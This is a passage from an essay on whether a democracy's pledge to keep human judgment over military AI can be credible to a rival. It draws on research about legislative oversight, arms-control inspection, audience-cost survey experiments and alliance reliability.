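Posner and Vermeule, two law professors, doubt that Congress and the courts can watch the executive closely enough for any of this to work well in national security. Members of Congress may have expert staff, but those experts can do little without raw information, which the executive holds. The executive says that legislators leak, and there are so many of them that it is hard to find out who did. Close monitoring benefits Congress as a whole, but individual members have to do the work, so each is tempted to leave it to others. Party loyalty weakens monitoring further when the president's party controls Congress. Posner and Vermeule compare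 about 22,000 congressional staff, who had to cover every subject, with about 2.6 million civilian employees in the executive branch and almost 1.2 million people in the armed forces.

Judges are worse placed to oversee the government because most are generalists who depend on what the parties tell them, and they have no easy way to check a government claim that a lawsuit would expose state secrets. Posner and Vermeule argue that oversight leaves a gap that grows in wars and emergencies, though they do not claim that it always fails.

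Kriner (2009), who studied congressional oversight of the war in Iraq, agrees that partisan interests are the main obstacle to sustained scrutiny. He also found that when Congress does use its powers, it can shift public opinion and so press a president to change course. But the Iraq war was in the news every day. To hold a hearing on how a targeting program is used, members would first have to persuade the executive to share information about it, and the rules for some programs keep that information from most legislators.

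Oversight also varies among democracies. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) reports wide variation within British-style parliaments, other European parliaments and presidential systems, although its researchers had expected the three groups to differ from one another. Oversight depended on how many oversight bodies a legislature had, what they focused on, and how far the executive controlled them. Many democracies have no committee devoted to defense.

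Posner and Vermeule argue that if Congress and the courts cannot vouch for a president, he has to make himself credible by doing something that would hurt a dishonest president more than an honest one. He might appoint opponents to posts where they would see the evidence, as Franklin Roosevelt did when he brought the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox into his wartime cabinet. He might seek the consent of foreign governments that do not share his private interests. Or he might promise to follow the findings of an independent commission. Posner and Vermeule suggest that George W. Bush could have promised not to invade Iraq unless such a commission found substantial evidence of weapons of mass destruction. He would still have had the legal power to invade without that finding, but doing so would have badly damaged him politically.

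A president could do something similar with a pledge to keep human judgment over the use of force by promising not to waive the Pentagon's review of an autonomous weapon unless a bipartisan panel agreed. The promise would be more credible if the panel also had to announce each waiver.

Posner and Vermeule, however, are concerned with the public's trust in its own president, and a rival needs a different kind of trust. They define a well-motivated president as one who chooses the policies voters would choose if they knew what he knows. If fully informed voters would want him to delegate targeting to machines in secret, a president could break his word to Beijing and still meet this definition. A signal that reassures Americans that their president is serving them may therefore give a rival no evidence about whether he will keep a promise to foreigners.

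### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes this problem worse by adding a second kind of opacity to official secrecy. The first black box is the national security state. Courts and Congress depend on the executive for information and lack its expertise, so they may defer to it, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box*. The second is AI itself, because people have difficulty interpreting how a system works or telling how accurate it is.

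Secrecy mostly keeps information from outsiders, but the opacity of AI also hampers people with security clearances. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, describes her examples. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train an algorithm, particularly if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know what made an AI weapon fail, how much autonomy it had, or whether officials used AI to write a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also expects inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, to have more trouble.

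Fuller access to secrets would not be enough to verify a pledge that humans will exercise judgment over military AI, because a log of approvals does not show whether the officer had any means of judging the AI's recommendations.

Congress may also not want to scrutinize military AI closely. Deeks notes a bipartisan consensus that AI is key to winning a new cold war with China. Martin expects legislatures to secure a formal role in foreign commitments when they disagree with the executive, so if the two branches agree that the country must move quickly, legislators would have less reason to demand a say over its promises of restraint.

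Deeks mainly proposes a framework law that would restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and ban AI from nuclear command and control. The executive would have to report to Congress much as it does on covert action and risky cyber operations. It would also have to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, a requirement modeled on the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into hostilities. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI and perhaps an expert oversight board with access to classified information. She asks the executive for "radical transparency" about how it intends to use these systems.

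Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, welcomes reporting but doubts that the models used for covert operations and troop deployments fit AI. Those are distinct events that the executive can report. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions, so Congress would have to define which ones must be reported. Members might not understand the data they received. Patel also expects agencies used to secrecy to offer little information, and warns that published explanations could be boilerplate.

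Patel does see ways to publish more. Congress has already required the government to review important rulings of the secret foreign intelligence surveillance court for release, and the public has learned a good deal from those released. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told agencies to keep yearly inventories of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety. She suggests that agencies release unclassified summaries of these inventories.

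Most of these reforms would inform legislators behind closed doors, so a foreign analyst would learn only that legislators were watching. That might be enough if he trusted them to object and knew that their objections would become public. The published parts of the reforms would help him more directly. He could read a law banning AI from nuclear command and learn what the government had forbidden itself to do, but not whether it was obeying.

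Deeks also looks to less formal checks, including foreign allies, technology companies, journalists and whistleblowers. At a panel on the book in September 2025, she said she had become more pessimistic about the companies, which seemed to have lost interest in the ethics of their technology. Another panelist, Alan Rozenshtein, warned that a president could use AI to monitor whether officials throughout the executive branch were following his priorities. The officials best placed to report that human approval had become automatic would then have more reason to fear being found out.

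### Why the rival cannot simply inspect

If domestic overseers cannot vouch for a pledge, a state could let its rival inspect instead. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that states usually refuse because an inspector who learns enough to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

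In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. An agreement would save both the cost of an arms race or war, and the second state can use part of that saving to reward restraint. The first state keeps the agreement if cheating would put more at risk than it could expect to gain. If one ignores the lower value of future payoffs, the condition is:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

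Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward on offer, *G* is the value of being armed compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *S* is 10, *G* is 35, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 0.2, the agreement holds when the chance of detection is at least 0.5. If cheating becomes quicker and *λ* rises to 0.25, the chance of detection must be at least 0.7.

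The agreement must also be safe for the state under inspection. If inspections that catch more than 60 percent of attempts would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces, the first agreement is possible and the second is not. Autonomy in weapons probably resembles the second case, because software can be changed quickly and an inspector would have to get very close to detect the change. The model also assumes that a successful arms program becomes known at once, since a state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A government that secretly let machines choose targets might prefer to say nothing until a war, and the agreement would then depend even more on detection.

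Coe and Vaynman expect pairs of open states to reach arms agreements more easily. They think outsiders can learn more about an open society without being invited in, and that inspections expose fewer additional secrets where the press already reports on military affairs and civilian firms own the relevant sites. During the Cold War, Washington saw its openness as a disadvantage because it believed Moscow could learn more about American forces than Washington could learn about Soviet ones. It therefore favored inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

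The second advantage disappears when the software sits inside warships, command posts and air defenses, where an elected government has as much to hide as any other. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces, partly because they would have shown France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, how few reserves Britain had. Britain's navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

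A refusal to admit inspectors is also poor evidence of cheating. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his personal security office. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and Saddam feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A rival that treats the Pentagon's secrecy about its software as proof of a broken pledge could make the same mistake.

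Negotiators can sometimes give inspectors the information they need without exposing what a state needs to hide. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine why some technologies allow such arrangements and others do not. Inspection is harder when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses, and riskier when the technology is built into many other activities, and both conditions apply to military AI.

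Better sensors may not solve this. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman warns that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so states may resist it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the point to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Records of how chips are used could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computers. If a state withheld them for that reason, doubts about compliance would grow, and the other side would demand more access. Daley recommends monitoring systems that let the inspected state verify what they collect and disclose, though he says it is conjecture whether they can work against a hostile government. His example is easier to verify than a human-judgment pledge, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, while an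 officer can stop thinking about his approvals without using either.

### Accountability that comes later

Democracies might reconcile secrecy with honesty by delaying disclosure. Colaresi argues in *A Boom with Review* (2012) that some democracies can keep secrets now because their institutions let citizens examine those secrets later. He points to freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislative powers of investigation, and a free press. His book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) develops the argument. Citizens can more safely allow secrecy if they expect to learn eventually whether their leaders abused it.

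*Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis*, a research note on Colaresi's theory, reports his finding that states with stronger oversight of this kind spend more on their militaries, have more public support for military action and do better in crises. It also points out that nobody had yet shown that such states can act more secretly, and sets out to test this with data on military mobilizations carried out in private. If Colaresi is right, a rival has some reason to worry, because the institutions that make a democracy's secrets acceptable to its own citizens would also give it more freedom to hide things from everyone else.

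Helga Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, points out in her review of the book that the bodies that oversee democracies' secret services rarely examine foreign policy and concentrate on surveillance of the state's own citizens. Norwegians might therefore have a better chance of learning that the security service had tapped their phones than foreign governments would have of learning that a Norwegian weapon had chosen its own target.

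The prospect of later exposure can affect a leader's choice today, but delay weakens it. In the earlier example, a leader gained 10 by cheating and lost 20 if caught. If a punishment matters 10 percent less to her for each year it is delayed, certain exposure after six years is equivalent to losing about 10.6 today, so she keeps her promise. After seven years the equivalent loss is about 9.6, so she cheats. If the chance of exposure is only 60 percent, she cheats even when the delay is two years. She may also have left office by the time she is exposed, when voters can no longer remove her. Posner and Vermeule think that many presidents care about how historians will judge them, which would make later exposure matter more to them. But historians may forgive a broken promise that helped to win a war.

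A rival would suffer its losses before a democracy could hold anyone accountable for them. Van Buuren (2025), in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, distinguishes agreement to a policy in advance from accountability afterwards, and argues that accountability afterwards cannot give citizens adequate control over nuclear weapons, because a few people can start a nuclear war within minutes and nobody can reverse a launch. Van Buuren is writing about a democracy's own citizens, but the point applies with more force to a foreign government. For example, if a machine's false warning led to a strike on that government's radars, a parliamentary inquiry five years later would not restore them.

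Many of the rival's decisions are slower than that. A defense ministry may spend a decade deciding how far to automate its air defenses, and in that time inquiries, court rulings and released files may show whether the other government kept earlier promises. A good record would justify some confidence in the present pledge. In a crisis, the rival's officers would have only that record to rely on, and it would describe older systems run by people who had since left.

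## Survey experiments on broken promises and secrecy

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. History is a poor guide here because leaders who expect a heavy punishment tend to avoid the commitment or keep it, so the heaviest punishments rarely happen. Many political scientists have therefore turned to survey experiments. They write several versions of a short story about a foreign crisis that differ in one fact. Each respondent reads one version, picked at random, and then rates the president.

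Researchers randomly assign what each respondent reads, so the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. Suppose 50 percent of respondents approve of a president who sent troops abroad, but only 35 percent approve of one who did the same after promising not to. Apart from sampling error, the broken promise explains the 15-point gap.

Respondents in these experiments always learn about the breach from a neutral narrator, and no official denies it. In terms of the earlier worked example, the experiments set the chance of exposure at one and measure only the punishment.

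### Broken threats

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another he threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues 2015), which built on this design, reports that the president's approval in Tomz's experiment was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat. Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, strength and motives, and found audience costs across a wide range of conditions.

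When he asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent answered that the president had said one thing and done another. Most worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself. The worry about resolve would hardly apply to a government that secretly lets its air defenses choose their own targets, because doing so does not make it look irresolute.

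Only one of the two presidents in this comparison had threatened war, so some respondents may have disliked the threat more than the retreat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger designed a 2016 experiment to separate dislike of belligerence from dislike of inconsistency. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about consistency, and that the balance between the two motives depends heavily on who a leader's supporters are. A study of human-judgment pledges would need to make a similar distinction, because a drone that picked its own targets would anger some people even if their government had promised nothing.

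Party loyalty could also protect a leader from punishment. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for making a threat and backing down. This result supports relying on domestic punishment, which would deter a president much less if his own party always forgave him. But Trump had not yet governed, and voters may be more forgiving of a president they have spent years defending.

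### Broken promises to stay out

Levy and colleagues asked whether people who dislike inconsistency also punish a leader who promises not to use force and then uses it. In the summer of 2014, they recruited 2,226 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks. The respondents were younger, more often male and better educated than the country as a whole. They read that one country had invaded another and that the president had either said the United States would stay out or threatened to send forces if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent forces or did not. In some versions, a president who changed course explained that there was new information about American interests and that military experts agreed with the change.

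| President's first statement | What the president did | Approval, no reason given | Approval, citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| The US will stay out | Sent forces | 41% | 51% |
| Threat to send forces | Sent no forces | 29% | 65% |
| Threat to send forces | Sent forces | 53% | not tested |

To isolate the effect of breaking one's word, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up taking the same action. Among those who sent forces, approval was 12 points lower for the president who had promised to stay out than for the one who had threatened to go in. Among those who stayed out, approval was 22 points lower for the president who had made a threat than for the one who had made none. Breaking a promise of restraint therefore lowered approval, but only about half as much as making an empty threat.

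Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz measured audience costs without weighing them against the political cost of going to war. The table allows a rough version of that comparison for a president who has already promised to stay out. He gets 51 percent approval for keeping his word and 41 percent for breaking it, a loss of 10 points. If he cites new information when he breaks it, his approval is still 51 percent.

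That result is bad news for human-judgment pledges, because a government that lets machines make decisions can nearly always offer a reason. It can say that intelligence showed the enemy's systems reacting faster than any officer could, and it can find generals who agree. In the earlier worked example, the democratic leader expected to lose 12 by cheating. If new information shrank the punishment by five-sixths, as it did here (from 12 points of approval to 2), she would expect to lose only 2, and would break the pledge for a gain of 10, or even 3. Approval in a survey is only a rough stand-in for political punishment, but the excuse would have to work far less well in real life for the punishment to deter her.

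Levy and colleagues could not fully explain why people were more lenient about the promise. Respondents may have supplied the excuse themselves. Even when the story gave no reason for the change, they were 8 points more likely to think the president had received new information if he had gone in than if he had backed down. They may also have assumed that a promise to stay out applied only "at this time". Levy and colleagues suggest testing how people react to a flat "under no circumstances", which would help in judging pledges as loosely worded as the American directive.

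Respondents were much harsher about the effect on US credibility. After the broken promise, the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after the broken threat. Citing new information reduced this increase only modestly. The share who called the president incompetent rose by just 8 points. Respondents apparently saw that the country had damaged its credibility abroad but were willing to overlook it.

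The experiment had no group that read about a president who said nothing beforehand and then intervened, so part of the 12-point difference could be credit for carrying out a threat.

Even the 12-point penalty may not be stable. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and reported the results in a preprint, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). People again punished a president who backed down from a threat, but a president who promised to stay out and then went in got no less support than a consistent one. A 2017 experiment by Kai Quek, with a design similar to the 2014 one, however, found that people punish a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. The penalty for an empty threat has held up well, but the penalty for broken restraint appeared in only two of three experiments, so a defense ministry has less reason to rely on it.

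### Broken restraint judged from abroad

Patell and Guest cite a 2025 experiment by the political scientist Makito Takei as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. Of these studies, it comes closest to testing a restraint pledge, because the broken promise concerns peacetime military preparations. But Takei asked Americans about promises by China and Japan, so the experiment measures loss of reputation abroad and does not show that voters punish their own leaders.

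He surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024, matching the sample to the US population by gender, race and party. Everyone read that China and Japan were in conflict over a group of islands and over Taiwan. Some then read that China announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s, and others read that Japan did. Half of each group also read that the buildup departed from China's earlier commitment to rise peacefully or from the military restraint Japan has professed since the Second World War. Respondents then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

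The buildup was the same whether or not the respondent read about the commitment, so the method separates the effect of the broken promise from that of the buildup itself. In an earlier experiment, Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro (2021) found that Americans believed a Chinese assurance less, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, after reading that China had broken its word in another dispute. But in that scenario China had also behaved more aggressively, and either fact could have worried respondents.

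Takei found that news of the broken commitment lowered average belief in China's future promises by 0.40 on the four-point scale. The share of people who said they were likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Takei had predicted this difference, expecting people to blame a rival's bad conduct on its character and to excuse an ally's as a response to circumstances, especially when the ally's buildup might help them.

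The experiment cannot separate the effect of regime type from that of alliance, because China is an autocracy and an American rival, while Japan is a democracy and an American ally. If Takei's explanation is right, it also applies to the United States, even though it is a democracy. Beijing, which trusted the United States least to begin with, would punish a broken American pledge severely, while Tokyo and London might hardly mind, particularly if the automated weapons were there to defend them.

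The result is more impressive because respondents held China to its word even though no crisis was under way, their own country was not a party to the dispute, and the commitments were vague. But they had first read that the buildup could count as a breach, which is the point a government with a vague pledge would contest.

The damage was also fairly narrow. Takei asked four further questions about each country, such as whether respondents trusted its government and would work with it. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China suffered no more than Japan on these measures. He notes that his results show that breaking a promise damages a country's reputation, but not whether the prospect of that damage makes anyone believe the promise in the first place. The experiment also could not address promises broken in secret.

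### Secrecy and success

If a leader secretly breaks a human-judgment pledge, voters may object to both the broken promise and the concealment. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) measured how much Americans mind concealment by itself. She began with opinion polls, which suggest that Americans mind it a great deal. In a 2012 poll about stopping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, more people supported open military action than covert action. But a poll cannot separate a dislike of secrecy from other possible reasons to oppose covert action, such as expecting it to fail or to involve ugly methods.

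Myrick ran three experiments in November 2018, each with 1,000 American adults. Respondents read about a foreign crisis, such as a dictator who tortured his people and faced a rebellion. The US government sent the rebels money and weapons or a small military force, and it either informed the public or kept the operation completely secret. Respondents rated the government's action on a seven-point scale. They then learned that, a year later, the operation had either succeeded or failed, with no American deaths but many foreign civilian deaths, and they rated the action again.

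| | Effect of secrecy before the outcome | Effect of secrecy after the outcome | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: aid or troops | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Experiment 2: troops, some against public opinion | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Experiment 3: aid or troops, secrecy with no military benefit | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Secrecy lowered approval, most of all when the story made clear that military experts saw no use for it. But the effect of success was between 2.5 and 6.5 times as large, depending on the statistical model. In the first experiment, estimated approval was about 4.1 for a secret aid program that succeeded and about 3.1 for an open one that failed. The penalty for secrecy was roughly the same whether the program succeeded or failed.

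Two results may disappoint defenders of open government. Respondents objected to secrecy no more when the operation used troops than when it used money and weapons. When they read that more than 80 percent of the public opposed interfering, their approval fell, but they did not object more strongly to the government hiding what it did. In case the two-stage design had made people dwell on the outcome, Myrick also repeated the first experiment with a new sample who learned the outcome before giving any rating, and secrecy mattered even less to them.

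This suggests that voters would judge a secretly automated weapon mainly by its results. If it shot down a salvo of missiles, the government would probably lose little public support for having kept it secret. A leader would therefore have less to fear from breaking the pledge if she trusted the weapon to work.

The comparison is not exact, because the governments in these stories had never promised to be open. A government that breaks a public pledge while still professing it has lied, and lying may anger people more than silence does. The third experiment came nearest to testing this, since a government that hides an operation for no military reason seems to be hiding it from its own citizens. The penalty for secrecy there, measured after the outcome, was about three times as large as in the first experiment but still less than half the reward for success. Myrick expects partisanship to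 weaken the penalty further, with voters criticizing the other party's president for secrecy and excusing their own, but she did not test this. It would differ from the response to Trump's imagined empty threat, which people punished regardless of party.

### Whether observers trust democracies more

The evidence so far concerns punishment. A democratic pledge is more credible than others only if a rival also expects that punishment, and expects more of it in a democracy. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested these expectations for threats. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute over a US military base in a country next to "Country A". Country A was either a democracy or a dictatorship. Its leader either made no threat or threatened to remove the base by force, and in the end did nothing.

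The respondents were now in the position of the adversary. They expected an empty threat to lower the approval of Country A's leader among his own people by 27 percentage points in the democracy and by 30 in the dictatorship. The threat raised the share of respondents who expected an attack by 22 points when it came from a democracy and by 24 when it came from a dictatorship. Both effects were slightly larger for the dictatorship, but neither difference was statistically significant.

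Takei and colleagues set the story in either Europe or the Middle East, because people who read only the word "dictatorship" might picture a particular region and judge that instead. With about 350 people in each group, the study could still have missed a modest democratic advantage. It also treated all dictatorships alike, although Weeks expects a party-run state to punish its leader far more readily than a personal dictatorship does. Experiments in China and Russia have found that citizens there disapprove of leaders who back down, so the respondents may have been right not to see much difference between democracies and dictatorships.

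Ordinary Americans may not judge threats as analysts in a foreign defense ministry would. Takei and colleagues point to earlier work in which members of Israel's parliament judged other countries' resolve much as the American public did, which is some reason to think officials would answer similarly. Americans also live in a democracy and know that presidents fear elections. If they see no special reliability in a democracy's threats, an officer who has spent his career in an autocracy seems unlikely to see more. The case could differ in either direction for promises of restraint, since an observer might find a free press more useful for exposing a hidden program than for shaming a leader who retreats in public.

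### What a test of a human-judgment pledge would need

None of these experiments involved AI or a government that broke a promise to keep humans in charge of its weapons. The closest scenarios are a president who goes to war after saying he would not and a country that builds up its forces after saying it would show restraint. Both acts are public and easier to recognize as breaches than a change in how carefully an officer reads a screen.

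A direct test would combine elements of several of these designs. One group would read that a government had pledged to keep human judgment over the use of force, and another that it had never addressed the subject. Both would then read the same newspaper report that a military unit had let its weapons choose targets for a month. Some versions would add the defense ministry's claim that a commander had exercised appropriate judgment by switching the system on. Others would vary whether the weapons had worked. The same survey in a rival country would ask whether people there believed the government's next promise. The most useful measure would be the difference in approval between the government that broke its pledge and the one that had never made it.

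Ordinary polls on autonomous weapons cannot provide that number. A question about whether humans should make decisions to use force, if it doesn't describe a war, measures the kind of preference that shrank in Myrick's experiments once people learned the outcome. A large majority for human control would show that voters like the policy, but not that they would punish a government for abandoning it in a war that was going well.

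The hardest version of the test would tell some respondents that the rival had already handed its own decisions to machines. The leader could then use an excuse like the one that worked so well in the 2014 experiment and add that the other side had cheated first, so support for keeping the pledge would probably fall. The news would not need to be true, because the public can see inside the rival's command posts no better than the rival can see inside the leader's. Voters in both countries could therefore be ready to forgive a breach even while both governments were keeping the pledge.

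## Statistical comparisons of democracies and autocracies

In the survey experiments, people judged invented governments. Other researchers have compared how often real democracies and autocracies kept their promises. Human-judgment pledges are too recent and too hard to check for such a comparison, so a rival's analyst has to rely on the record of other promises. Political scientists have the most data on alliances, military threats and the laws of war, and a little on arms control.

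### Alliances

Most alliance treaties are public, and wars show whether governments honor them. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defense Research Establishment, says that the first statistical studies, in the 1980s, found that states joined their allies in war only 23 to 27 percent of the time. Those studies counted a state as unreliable whenever it stayed out of an ally's war, even if the treaty didn't require it to fight. The Southeast Asia treaty, for instance, committed the United States only against communist aggression. It did not oblige Washington to help Pakistan, a fellow member, in its 1971 war with India, although Storm notes that a separate 1959 agreement did.

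In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell examined what each treaty required, counted only the wars that triggered it, and found that states kept 74.5 percent of their commitments between 1816 and the end of the Second World War. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that non-democratic states and major powers were more likely to break their commitments, which she attributes to the milder consequences they face for doing so. These findings have opposite implications for promises by the United States, which is both a democracy and a major power. She also found that a state was much more likely to break a commitment if its power or its way of making policy had changed since it signed.

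Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the data to 2003 and found that states had honored only half of their commitments, rather than 75 percent. The rate was 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards, and it also varied a great deal with the type of promise.

| Type of alliance promise | How a state keeps it | Share honored, 1816–2003 |
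|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | By staying out of the partner's war | 78% |
| Offense | By joining the partner's attack | 74% |
| Defense | By fighting for a partner under attack | 41% |
| Nonaggression | By not attacking the partner | 37% |

Neutrality and nonaggression are both promises of restraint, but their rates are at opposite ends of the table. Temptation may explain the gap, since staying out of someone else's war usually saves lives and money, while attacking a neighbor may bring territory. If so, a state's record of keeping promises it had little reason to break is a poor guide to how it will behave when it would gain from breaking one. However, these rates cover all regimes together, so they don't show whether democracies did better within each type of promise.

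In the same data, the United States honored none of its alliance commitments after 1945. Storm finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that most American alliances have lasted, and attributes much of the result to the method. Researchers count an alliance only when an interstate war tests it, so they leave out any that deterred every attack. Suppose ten states promise to defend an ally and nine of them mean it. If attackers believe eight of the promises and test only the other two, one of which is sincere, the recorded rate is 50 percent although the true rate is 90 percent.

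The method also requires a state to enter the war itself. In 1958, China shelled islands held by the government in Taiwan. The United States reinforced its fleet and helped escort supply ships but did not fight China. Storm uses this crisis to question whether such help should count as a violation.

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, analyzed wars and found democracies less likely than other states to intervene for an ally. They argued that shifting majorities, interest groups and changes of leader make it harder for a democracy to send troops. Some scholars had inferred that democracies were better allies from the fact that their alliances lasted longer, but Gartzke and Gleditsch objected that a treaty can last for decades without anyone honoring it in a war. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance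 Partners*, summarize their own later study, which found no effect of domestic institutions on reliability. It found that reliability depended on a state's geopolitical situation and its opportunities to break its commitments. They point out that Poland raised its military budget by 60 percent, and asked to host American nuclear weapons, after President Biden had pledged to defend "every inch" of NATO territory.

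If Gartzke and Gleditsch are right, the weakness they describe might help a democracy keep a promise of restraint. A democracy that struggles to assemble a majority for war should also struggle to assemble one for an autonomous weapons program that the public knows about. But a commander can change a weapon's settings without a majority. And if Nieman and Gibler are right that states default when they have the opportunity, states that run weapons software inside classified systems have that opportunity every day.

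### New leaders

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, used treaties from 1919 to 1989 to test whether states kept their military alliances after a change of leader. They separated changes that brought a different set of domestic supporters to power from those that did not. A Democratic president who succeeds a Republican relies on different voters and donors, while a vice president who takes over after a death in office mostly inherits the old ones. Changes in the supporting coalition made states less likely to keep their alliances, but they conclude that democratic institutions weakened this effect.

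The pattern also appears in some areas of foreign policy beyond alliances. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll 2015) found that votes in the United Nations shifted after such changes, and shifted more in autocracies. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) found a similar result for economic sanctions, but little change in trade for either kind of state. Leeds and Mattes argue that democracies are more consistent because the way they choose leaders and make policy gives new leaders less reason, and less room, to change course.

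Democracies change leaders more often, so the number of changes matters as well as the effect of each one. In an example with invented figures, a democracy gets a new coalition every eight years, and each new coalition has a 5 percent chance of dropping a given commitment. An autocracy gets one every twenty years, with a 20 percent chance. Over forty years, the commitment has a 77 percent chance of surviving five changes in the democracy and a 64 percent chance of surviving two in the autocracy. If the democratic risk per change were 10 percent, the democracy's figure would fall to 59 percent, and the commitment would be more likely to survive in the autocracy.

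These findings partly address Patell and Guest's worry that the promiser's intentions may change, but they apply less well to a directive than to a treaty. An American president who wants to leave a defense treaty has to face the senators, officials and allies who have built their plans around it. Few of the policymaking rules that Leeds and Mattes describe would slow down a deputy secretary who rewrote Directive 3000.09. The data also cover only decisions that other governments could see, such as votes and treaty withdrawals, so a new leader who kept the text but quietly loosened the practice would appear in them as continuing the policy.

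### Threats

Studies of threats examine whether opponents take democracies more seriously than autocracies. This is closer to the problem a rival faces in judging a promise of restraint than whether democracies are actually more reliable. Several early studies found that opponents do take democracies more seriously. They mostly used lists of military disputes and counted a threat as effective if the target did not respond militarily.

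Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reexamined this evidence in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They found that the lists contained few threats at all, and few successful ones by democracies. For example, a state may seize a foreign fishing boat without provoking a military response, but it may have demanded nothing and its target may have given up nothing. Downes and Sechser instead used a data set of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something of another and backed the demand with a threat of force. In these episodes, democracies got their way no more often than other states.

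Downes and Sechser's result is not conclusive, because their count leaves out threats that leaders avoided for fear of having to abandon them. In *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015), Shuhei Kurizaki and Taehee Whang used a statistical model of crisis bargaining to estimate the costs of backing down, including those that leaders avoided. They concluded that democratic leaders face larger costs and that their opponents are more likely to give way as a result. Their estimate depends on whether the model correctly describes how leaders bargain, while Downes and Sechser's comparison needs fewer assumptions. A cautious reading is that democracies may have an advantage in making threats, but probably a small one.

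### The laws of war and arms control

The laws of war are closer to a pledge to keep human judgment in the use of force, because they restrain how a state fights. In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco examined every interstate war from 1900 to 2003. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions did not intentionally kill fewer civilians than states that had not, and the same was true of democratic signatories. Regime type did not explain the killing either. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against insurgents and wars for expansive aims, where leaders thought that attacking civilians would force a surrender or ruin the enemy's economy.

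James Morrow reached a more encouraging conclusion in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He rated the conduct of each side in twentieth-century interstate wars across nine areas of law, including prisoners of war, chemical and biological weapons, aerial bombing and the treatment of civilians. Democracies broke the rules less only if they had ratified the relevant treaty, and ratification did not have the same effect on autocracies. The two sides in a war also tended to match each other's violations, particularly when both had ratified.

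The two studies measured different things, and both could be right. A democracy may feed its prisoners and not use poison gas, but still bomb cities because its generals think this will end the war. Killing civilians is the kind of violation that leaders are most tempted to commit for military gain, and Valentino, Huth and Croco found no democratic advantage in avoiding it.

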